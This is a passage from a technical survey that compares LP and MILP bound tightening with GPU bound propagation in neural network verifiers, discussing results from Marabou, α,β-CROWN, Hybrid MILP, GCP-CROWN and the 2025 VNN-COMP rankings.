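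RefineZono and Liao and colleagues do the reverse and use most of their binary variables in the early layers, where MILPs are quicker to solve. Badilla and colleagues didn't test their hybrid, and they allowed an hour for each bound, so their results are weak evidence of which choice is better under a realistic time limit.

The comparison also favours tightening because it leaves out the time tightening takes and because its crude bounds are looser than those from ordinary interval propagation, which most verifiers could use with almost no extra computation.

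### MILP solvers: 1,080 networks with LP tightening

The 57% figure from Plate and colleagues is the broadest recent measurement of LP tightening. It is a geometric mean of the ratios for individual networks, so a halving on one network and a doubling on another cancel out. It covers only the problems that Gurobi solved with both sets of bounds.

Plate and colleagues don't say whether the time includes solving the LPs. They describe the ratio as a comparison of the solver's times with the tightened and original bounds, which suggests that it doesn't. If so, tightening saves time overall on a typical network only if it takes less than 43% of the original solving time. Their largest networks have ten hidden layers of 50 neurons, which require up to 1,000 LPs. If each LP took 10 milliseconds, tightening would take 10 seconds and would save time overall only on problems that originally took more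 than 23 seconds.

Gurobi solved 912 of the 1,080 problems with tightened bounds and 911 without. This is consistent with the time savings, because a 43% cut brings a problem under the five-minute limit only if it previously needed between 300 and about 526 seconds. Few problems fall in that range, since solving times for such problems vary over several orders of magnitude.

Two thirds of the networks use a clipped ReLU, which caps each neuron's output at 2 or 5. LP tightening narrows their bounds less because clipping already stops the bounds from growing with depth. The effect on ordinary ReLU networks could be larger than the average across all the networks.

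Another experiment by Plate and colleagues helps explain where the savings come from. A ReLU network computes the same function if one neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by a positive number and its outgoing weights are divided by it. They chose these multipliers to make the weights as small as possible. In the 360 networks with ordinary ReLUs, this reduced the average distance between l and u to 39% of its original value, a larger reduction than LP tightening achieved across all 1,080 networks. Yet it fixed no additional ReLUs, and Gurobi's time fell only to 94% of its original value.

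Scaling down a neuron shrinks its triangle relaxation and its true range by the same factor, so the relaxation is no tighter relative to the values the neuron can take. The distance between the bounds l and u is therefore a poor measure of success when comparing different networks or versions of the same network. Verification takes less time when the bounds move closer to the neuron's true range.

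### SMT-based verifiers: one pass at Marabou's root

There is less evidence for SMT-based verifiers, and their baseline is harder to improve on. The MILP studies above compare tightening with interval arithmetic or a cruder method, whereas Marabou starts with DeepPoly and reruns it throughout the search. As splits fix more ReLUs, DeepPoly's bounds improve and may match some of those that tightening at the root found earlier. Iterative propagation, Marabou's older root method, solved at most about 1% more queries.

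Shmuel and Katz measured a much larger gain in 2026. Their method replaces Marabou's first run of DeepPoly with a loop of up to ten rounds:

1. DeepPoly computes bounds for every neuron.
2. A score adapted from a branching rule selects two or three unstable neurons in one layer.
3. The method derives linear constraints that link these neurons, and tightens the constraints by considering each combination of their phases separately.
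4. Gurobi solves LPs that include the new constraints, first going forward from the inputs and then backward from the unsafe outputs.

The loop ends early if a round changes no bound or proves the query UNSAT. If the query is still unsolved after the loop, Marabou searches as usual with DeepPoly, because repeating the loop during the search would take far too long.

They tested the method on robustness queries for six digit classifiers, with almost four hours per query on a machine with two cores:

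| Activation functions | Queries | Solved with DeepPoly | Solved with the root pass | Average time with DeepPoly | Average time with the root pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5×100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 129 s | 67 s |
| Leaky ReLU, 8×100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 501 s | 294 s |
| Leaky ReLU, 14×28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 16 s | 1,321 s |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 6,742 s | 6,138 s |
| ReLU, multiplication and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 46 s | 54 s |
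| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 19 s | 22 s |
| All | 344 | 202 | 301 | 751 s | 619 s |

According to the paper's text, the baseline solved 156 queries on the first four networks, but the rows of the paper's table add up to 174. The larger number is probably right, because it fits the overall total of 202 and the 40% improvement that the text reports for these networks.

Of the 99 additional queries, 65 come from the network with eight layers of 100 neurons. On the smaller network of the same type, DeepPoly already solved 97 of 100 queries, which left little room for improvement. The method therefore helped most where the baseline often failed, but it didn't help on every difficult set of queries, since both versions solved 18 of 36 on the fourth network.

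The average times are hard to compare because each covers only the queries that version solved. In the third row, three additional queries that took about three and a half hours each would explain the whole rise in the average from 16 seconds to 1,321, even if the root pass didn't slow Marabou on ordinary queries. The overall reduction of 17% is hard to interpret for the same reason.

Shmuel and Katz report that easy queries became slower. For every network except the last, plain Marabou was faster on dozens of queries that both versions solved quickly. A short search before the root pass would avoid most of this slowdown.

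A third version derived constraints for nearly all the unstable neurons instead of two or three. It solved only 94 queries in total, fewer than half as many as plain Marabou. On the first network it solved 40, in an average of 5,003 seconds, while plain Marabou solved 97. But on the network with multiplication and softmax it solved all 36, while the lighter pass solved 29 and DeepPoly solved 10. Its average time there was 6,485 seconds. So even a very slow root pass can help by solving queries that the alternatives can't.

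The three versions differ only in their first step, so comparing them shows the effect of the whole root pass, but not of the LPs alone. Every version that solves LPs includes the constraints that link several neurons, so those constraints may account for most of the gain. None of the six networks uses only ReLUs. Four use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by a small number instead of replacing them with zero. A verifier can split leaky ReLUs into two linear cases, as it does with ReLUs, but the results for ordinary ReLU networks could be better or worse.

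### Which queries are worth the time

Tightening is most worthwhile on hard queries, because it can save at most the search time that would remain after the fast methods have run. Ten minutes of tightening was worthwhile for the oil field, but it would have been wasted on any of Tjeng and colleagues' typical images.

Hard SAT queries are a partial exception. The verifier can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, and it then needs no further bounds, so it makes sense to run a fast attack before starting a long bound-tightening pass. On an UNSAT query, the verifier has to close every branch, so each branch that tighter bounds remove definitely saves work.

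Tightening also helps more when many unstable ReLUs are nearly fixed. Suppose DeepPoly bounds one neuron between −4 and 0.3 and another between −3 and 3. If the first neuron's true maximum is −0.1, a slightly better bound fixes its ReLU, and the verifier never has to split on it. If the second neuron's true range is −2.5 to 2.5, even exact bounds only make its triangle relaxation a little smaller.

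Running the network on some allowed inputs identifies many ReLUs whose input can be either positive or negative. Bounds that cover all allowed inputs cannot fix these ReLUs as active or inactive. If this rules out 150 of 200 unstable ReLUs, at most 50 can be fixed, unless the LP or MILP also requires the network's output to be unsafe. The best candidates are those whose bounds only just cross zero. If there are hardly any of these, the time is probably better spent on the search.

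If an LP pass has already run and the query is still open, more LPs of the same kind will not help much, because their bounds can't be tighter than the triangle relaxation allows, a limit that Salman and colleagues described. The remaining options are MILPs, constraints that link several neurons, or case splits. Grimstad and Andersson's results suggest that MILPs are worth trying if the search would otherwise take at least several minutes and each MILP has a short time limit.

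Whether tightening saves time overall also depends on the solver. On the classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier averaged 3.5 seconds per image with Gurobi, 19 with the open-source solver Cbc and 36 with GLPK. A tightening pass that saves time with Gurobi may not do so for users without a Gurobi licence, unless the slower solver also does the search.

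## How does the method compare with fast bound propagation on GPUs?

Most measurements so far come from verifiers that search on CPUs. The strongest verifiers now search on GPUs, which process search nodes so quickly that a tightening pass has to remove far more nodes to save time.

### Why GPU verifiers mostly avoid LP solvers

Early branch-and-bound verifiers called an LP solver at every node. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on general cutting planes, write that these solvers do not scale well to large networks. They say bound propagation is two to three orders of magnitude faster than giving the query to a general solver. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, also say that the LP relaxation takes too much computation to scale in practice.

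The simplex method takes many steps, each of which depends on the one before. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a GPU can perform for all the neurons in a layer and for many subqueries at once. The best-known verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound. With the settings Liao and colleagues used for small digit classifiers, it processes up to 1,024 subqueries per batch.

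Zhang and colleagues' results from 2022 show what this speed makes possible. The table gives averages over 100 queries about one small convolutional network, with a limit of one hour per query:

| Verifier | Source of the bounds at each node | Nodes | Time | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaB-SR | LP solver | 1,021 | 2,368 s | 36% |
| Gurobi, starting from α-CROWN's neuron bounds | Gurobi's own LPs and cutting planes | 8,523 | 336 s | 3% |
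| β-CROWN | bound propagation on a GPU | 208,018 | 118 s | 3% |

BaB-SR took about 2.3 seconds per node and β-CROWN about 0.6 milliseconds. The BaB-SR figures come from earlier publications that used other hardware, so the ratio of about 4,000 is only rough. Gurobi needed about 1/24 as many nodes as β-CROWN but took almost three times as long.

β-CROWN could search 220,000 nodes in the 125 seconds that the tightening pass takes in the earlier example. The average tree in this test has fewer nodes, so a pass that long could save time only on the hardest queries.

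### Adjusting slopes instead of solving an LP

CROWN bounds the output of an unstable ReLU from below with r ≥ αz, where the slope α is between 0 and 1. α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient steps.

Neuron b from the earlier sections shows the effect. Its value is 2r₁ + r₂ − 4.5, with a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂. Replacing the two ReLU outputs with their lower lines gives

b ≥ 2α₁(x₁ + x₂) + α₂(x₁ − x₂) − 4.5.

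For inputs between −1 and 1, the smallest value of the right-hand side is −4.5 − 2·max(2α₁, α₂). If both slopes are 1/2, the lower bound is −6.5. Reducing α₁ to 1/4 raises it to −5.5, and setting both slopes to 0 raises it to −4.5, which equals both the LP bound and the true minimum. All three bounds are valid, so the verifier can stop after any step and keep the best bound so far.

This calculation works on the dual of the triangle LP, so it searches for good constraint multipliers rather than neuron values. The triangle has two lower edges, r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z. Adding them with weights 1 − α and α gives r ≥ αz, so the slope α is determined by how a multiplier is divided between the two edges. As with the safe-bound formula for interrupted LPs, suboptimal multipliers still give a valid bound, apart from rounding errors.

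β-CROWN adds a multiplier for each case split. The small network from Swisa and Katz has p = 2x₁ and q = x₁ − x₂, with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1. Without a split, p can be as low as −2. In the branch where q is active, x₁ − x₂ is at least 0, so subtracting any positive multiple of it from p gives a lower bound on p. With a multiplier of 2,

p ≥ 2x₁ − 2(x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂ ≥ 0,

which fixes the ReLU of p as active. The gradient steps adjust these multipliers together with the slopes.

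### When this matches an LP, and when it does better

If the bounds l and u are fixed for every hidden neuron, α-CROWN cannot give a tighter bound than the triangle LP, because it only combines the LP's constraints. It can match the LP's bound if the gradient steps find the best slopes and l and u are no tighter than the bounds that the relaxation of the earlier layers already implies.

The second condition fails when the neuron bounds come from MILPs. Take the neuron c = 2r₁ + r₂ − 3, whose true maximum is 1, although the relaxation of the earlier layers allows 2. Suppose a MILP has established the bounds −3 and 1, and the verifier is now computing an upper bound on the output of c's ReLU. The triangle's upper edge limits this output to (c + 3)/4. An LP also uses the triangle's lower edge, which together with the upper edge implies c ≤ 1, so it returns 1. α-CROWN uses only the upper edge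 here and then substitutes c's formula, which can reach 2, so it returns 1.25. A verifier that uses MILP bounds should therefore add c ≤ 1 to the propagation as a separate constraint with its own multiplier. In this example, a multiplier of 1/4 recovers the LP's bound.

α-CROWN can also give a tighter bound than an LP whose hidden bounds are fixed. According to the team's description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it optimizes the bounds of the hidden layers jointly with the final one. For neuron b, this lowers the limit on its ReLU's output from 1.25 with fixed interval bounds to 0.5, the same improvement that LP tightening gave earlier, but without solving an LP.

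This advantage disappears if LPs have already tightened every hidden neuron in order, starting from the input. Each of those bounds is the tightest that the triangle relaxations allow, so no choice of slopes can improve on it when both methods use the same constraints. But a well-tuned α-CROWN run can come close in much less time, so per-neuron LPs add little in a GPU verifier. MILPs can still tighten the bounds a lot. In the rolling-horizon experiment by Zhao and colleagues, MILPs left fewer than half as many ReLUs unstable as α-CROWN did.

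### What the competition rankings measure

VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, ranked seven tools in its main track in 2025. Each team chose between machines of equal cost, either with a GPU or with 64 virtual processors and no GPU:

| Place | Tool | Score | Queries solved | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | GPU |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | GPU |
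| 3 | PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | no GPU |
| 4 | CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | GPU |
| 5 | NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | GPU |
| 6 | nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | no GPU |
| 7 | SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | no GPU |

The best tool on each of the 16 benchmarks gets 100 points. The organizers also calculated scores that accept counterexamples with a tiny numerical error. Under that scoring, α,β-CROWN was the best tool on every benchmark, with 1,600 points. Kaulen and colleagues write that the best tools seem to be converging on GPU bound propagation with branch and bound.

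Marabou is not among the seven. According to Liao and colleagues, it came second in 2023 and third in 2024. NeuralSAT runs an SMT-style search on a GPU, learns clauses from conflicts and uses Gurobi for its LPs. It came second in 2025, which shows that this kind of search can compete on GPUs. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next competition for 24 and 25 July 2026, so the order may have changed since.

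These rankings are weak evidence about whether per-neuron tightening is worthwhile, mainly because the time limits are short. A benchmark's queries may take at most six hours in total. The limit per query was 116 seconds for the ACAS Xu networks, 100 seconds for two sets of large image classifiers and 20 seconds for a set of sentence classifiers. A 125-second pass would have exceeded every one of these limits before the search began. Even on an ACAS Xu network, where one pass has up to 600 programs, a single processor core would have less than 0.2 seconds for each.

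Other features of the competition also make the effect of tightening hard to see. About 42% of the queries that α,β-CROWN solved were SAT, so a counterexample settled them. A tool gets no points on benchmarks it doesn't enter, and nnenum entered only 11 of the 16. The ranking also doesn't compare tools that call solvers with tools that don't, because α,β-CROWN passes smaller networks to a MILP solver, using neuron bounds from α-CROWN. Its team needed a Gurobi licence for some of the benchmarks.

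### Hybrid MILP on hard queries

Hybrid MILP, by Liao and colleagues, is a more direct test of tightening. It first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 seconds, or 30 seconds on the two largest of the hard networks. If α,β-CROWN neither verifies an image nor finds a counterexample, Hybrid MILP bounds the neurons layer by layer with partial MILPs, using solution-aware scoring to choose which ReLUs to open.

The test used five digit classifiers and the convolutional network CNN-B-Adv, all known to be hard to verify, with the first 100 images of each dataset. Liao and colleagues ran it on a workstation with a 32-core AMD Threadripper 7970X CPU, 256 GB of memory and two NVIDIA RTX 4090 GPUs. The partial MILPs used 20 CPU threads, while α,β-CROWN used more than 4,096 GPU threads.

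The table gives the share of images left undecided, with the average time per image in brackets. The refined version of α,β-CROWN first bounds neurons in the early layers with full MILPs and then searches as usual.

| Network | ReLUs | α,β-CROWN, limit 2,000 s | Refined α,β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 500 | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| MNIST 5×200 | 1,000 | 46% (930 s) | 9% (80 s) | 8% (71 s) |
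| MNIST 8×100 | 800 | 58% (1,163 s) | 21% (102 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| MNIST 8×200 | 1,600 | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| MNIST 6×500 | 3,000 | 50% (1,002 s) | could not run | 10% (402 s) |
| CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 20% (373 s) | could not run | 11% (417 s) |

Hybrid MILP left 8–15% of the images undecided, compared with 20–58% for α,β-CROWN. On the four smallest networks, Hybrid MILP was also more than ten times faster on average, because α,β-CROWN ran until the time limit on about half the images.

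The averages include the easy images, which never reach the partial MILPs. On MNIST 5×100, the figures imply roughly 70 seconds of MILP solving for each image left undecided by the first, 10-second run. On CNN-B-Adv, they imply about half an hour per undecided image. α,β-CROWN left 22% of the CNN-B-Adv images undecided after 30 seconds. Raising its time limit to 2,000 seconds reduced this to 20%, while partial MILPs reduced it to 11% with a similar average time.

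Three other complete methods did no better than α,β-CROWN or only slightly better on MNIST 5×100, even with a limit of 10,000 seconds per image. An attack found counterexamples for enough images to show that no verifier could verify more than 90%:

| Method | Images verified | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou 2.0 | 28% | 6,200 s |
| Full MILP | 40% | 6,100 s |
| nnenum | 49% | 4,995 s |
| α,β-CROWN, limit 2,000 s | 40% | 1,026 s |
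| Hybrid MILP | 77% | 46 s |

Liao and colleagues list their settings for α,β-CROWN and Hybrid MILP but not for Marabou, so the result doesn't show how Marabou would perform with its own LP or MILP tightening at the root.

### Why more search time helped so little

Liao and colleagues attribute this to the number of branches. That number can double with each additional ReLU the verifier has to split, while the number of branches it processes grows only in proportion to the time, so 200 times as much time is enough for fewer than eight more levels of complete splitting. On MNIST 5×100, raising α,β-CROWN's limit from 10 seconds to 2,000 reduced the undecided share only from 57% to 50%. Hybrid MILP avoids this growth in branches by solving many small programs instead.

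They attribute the large trees to how the networks were trained, not to their size. None of the six networks was trained specifically to be easy to verify. For comparison, they included a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs that was trained for verification. α,β-CROWN decided every image on it in about 2 seconds, but the network classified only 29% of the images correctly.

The refined version of α,β-CROWN supports the view that tight neuron bounds explain why fewer images are left undecided. On MNIST 5×100, it left as few images undecided as Hybrid MILP, although it uses full MILPs and a GPU search instead of partial MILPs. Its developers had earlier reported 14–20% undecided on the four smallest networks, using 1,000 images, and these figures don't depend on Liao and colleagues' runs. Opening only a few ReLUs matters more as networks grow. On MNIST 8×200, the refined version could solve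 full MILPs for only some of the neurons and left twice as many images undecided as Hybrid MILP, and it could not run on the two largest networks.

The comparison has limits. Liao and colleagues chose the networks because they are hard to verify, and five of the six are fully connected digit classifiers from the same collection. On easy queries, Hybrid MILP behaves like α,β-CROWN because it stops after the first step. With 100 images per network, the difference between 8% and 9% on MNIST 5×200 is one image, though chance cannot explain a difference of 40 points. Liao and colleagues also developed Hybrid MILP, chose its settings and ran its main competitor, using the parameters published by the competitor's developers except for the time limit.

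The paper's most extreme example is one image on the MNIST 6×500 network. α,β-CROWN verified it only for perturbations up to 0.0467 within 10,000 seconds, while partial MILPs verified it up to about 0.105. (The paper prints 1.054, but a counterexample exists near 0.11.) With perturbations of 0.1, each MILP took 45 seconds on average and the slowest took 310, compared with 1.4 and 3.5 seconds at the usual perturbation of 0.035.

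### Taking cutting planes from a MILP solver

Zhang and colleagues' GCP-CROWN uses a MILP solver to supply cutting planes rather than neuron bounds. The GPU search uses these planes to tighten its bounds at every node.

For neuron b, the constraint r₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ from Tjandraatmadja and colleagues is enough to give the exact upper bound. Since x₂ = (a₁ − a₂)/2, this is the same as r₂ ≤ 1 − (a₁ − a₂)/2, which links two neurons in the same layer. Ordinary CROWN can't use such a constraint. GCP-CROWN gives every cutting plane its own multiplier and adjusts it by gradient steps, as it does the slopes, so it doesn't need an LP solver.

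The cutting planes come from CPLEX because Gurobi can't export the ones it generates. Zhang and colleagues turn off branching in CPLEX and run it on the CPU while the GPU searches, without making the GPU wait. Whenever new cutting planes arrive, the search adds them to the remaining subqueries. They are valid in every branch because CPLEX derives them from the original query. The search processes the easiest subqueries first so that the harder ones can use cutting planes that arrive later.

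GCP-CROWN solved all 100 queries from the first table in this section. It averaged 2,581 search-tree nodes and 4 seconds per query, compared with 208,018 nodes and 118 seconds for β-CROWN. On a harder benchmark from the 2021 competition, GCP-CROWN verified 23 of the 27 queries for which an attack found no counterexample. α,β-CROWN had verified 11 of them in the competition, and Gurobi with α-CROWN's neuron bounds verified 15.

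The gain was much smaller on CNN-B-Adv, where GCP-CROWN verified 48.5% of the images, β-CROWN 46.5%, and Gurobi with α-CROWN's bounds 27%. GCP-CROWN left 16.5% of images undecided and took 58 seconds per image on average, while Hybrid MILP left 11% undecided and took 417 seconds. The two methods were tested on different images. Liao and colleagues did not run GCP-CROWN because they had no access to CPLEX.

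Zhou and colleagues explain that on large networks a MILP solver may return no cutting planes before the time limit. Their method, BICCOS, derives cutting planes from the search tree instead. If the verifier closes a branch in which two ReLUs are inactive, no counterexample can have both of them inactive. BICCOS expresses this as d₁ + d₂ ≥ 1, where d₁ and d₂ are the ReLUs' relaxed binary variables. Planet stored the same kind of fact as a clause, but the linear constraint can also tighten bounds in branches that have not yet split on either ReLU. BICCOS then tries to drop ReLUs that the proof did not need, since a constraint on fewer ReLUs rules out more cases. It also searches several shallow trees before the main search to collect constraints early.

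In 2025 the α,β-CROWN team added Clip-and-Verify, which tightens the bounds of hidden neurons during the search and discards parts of the input set that cannot contain a counterexample. The team says in the competition report that this cut problem size and running time by more than half for networks that certify the stability of a controller.
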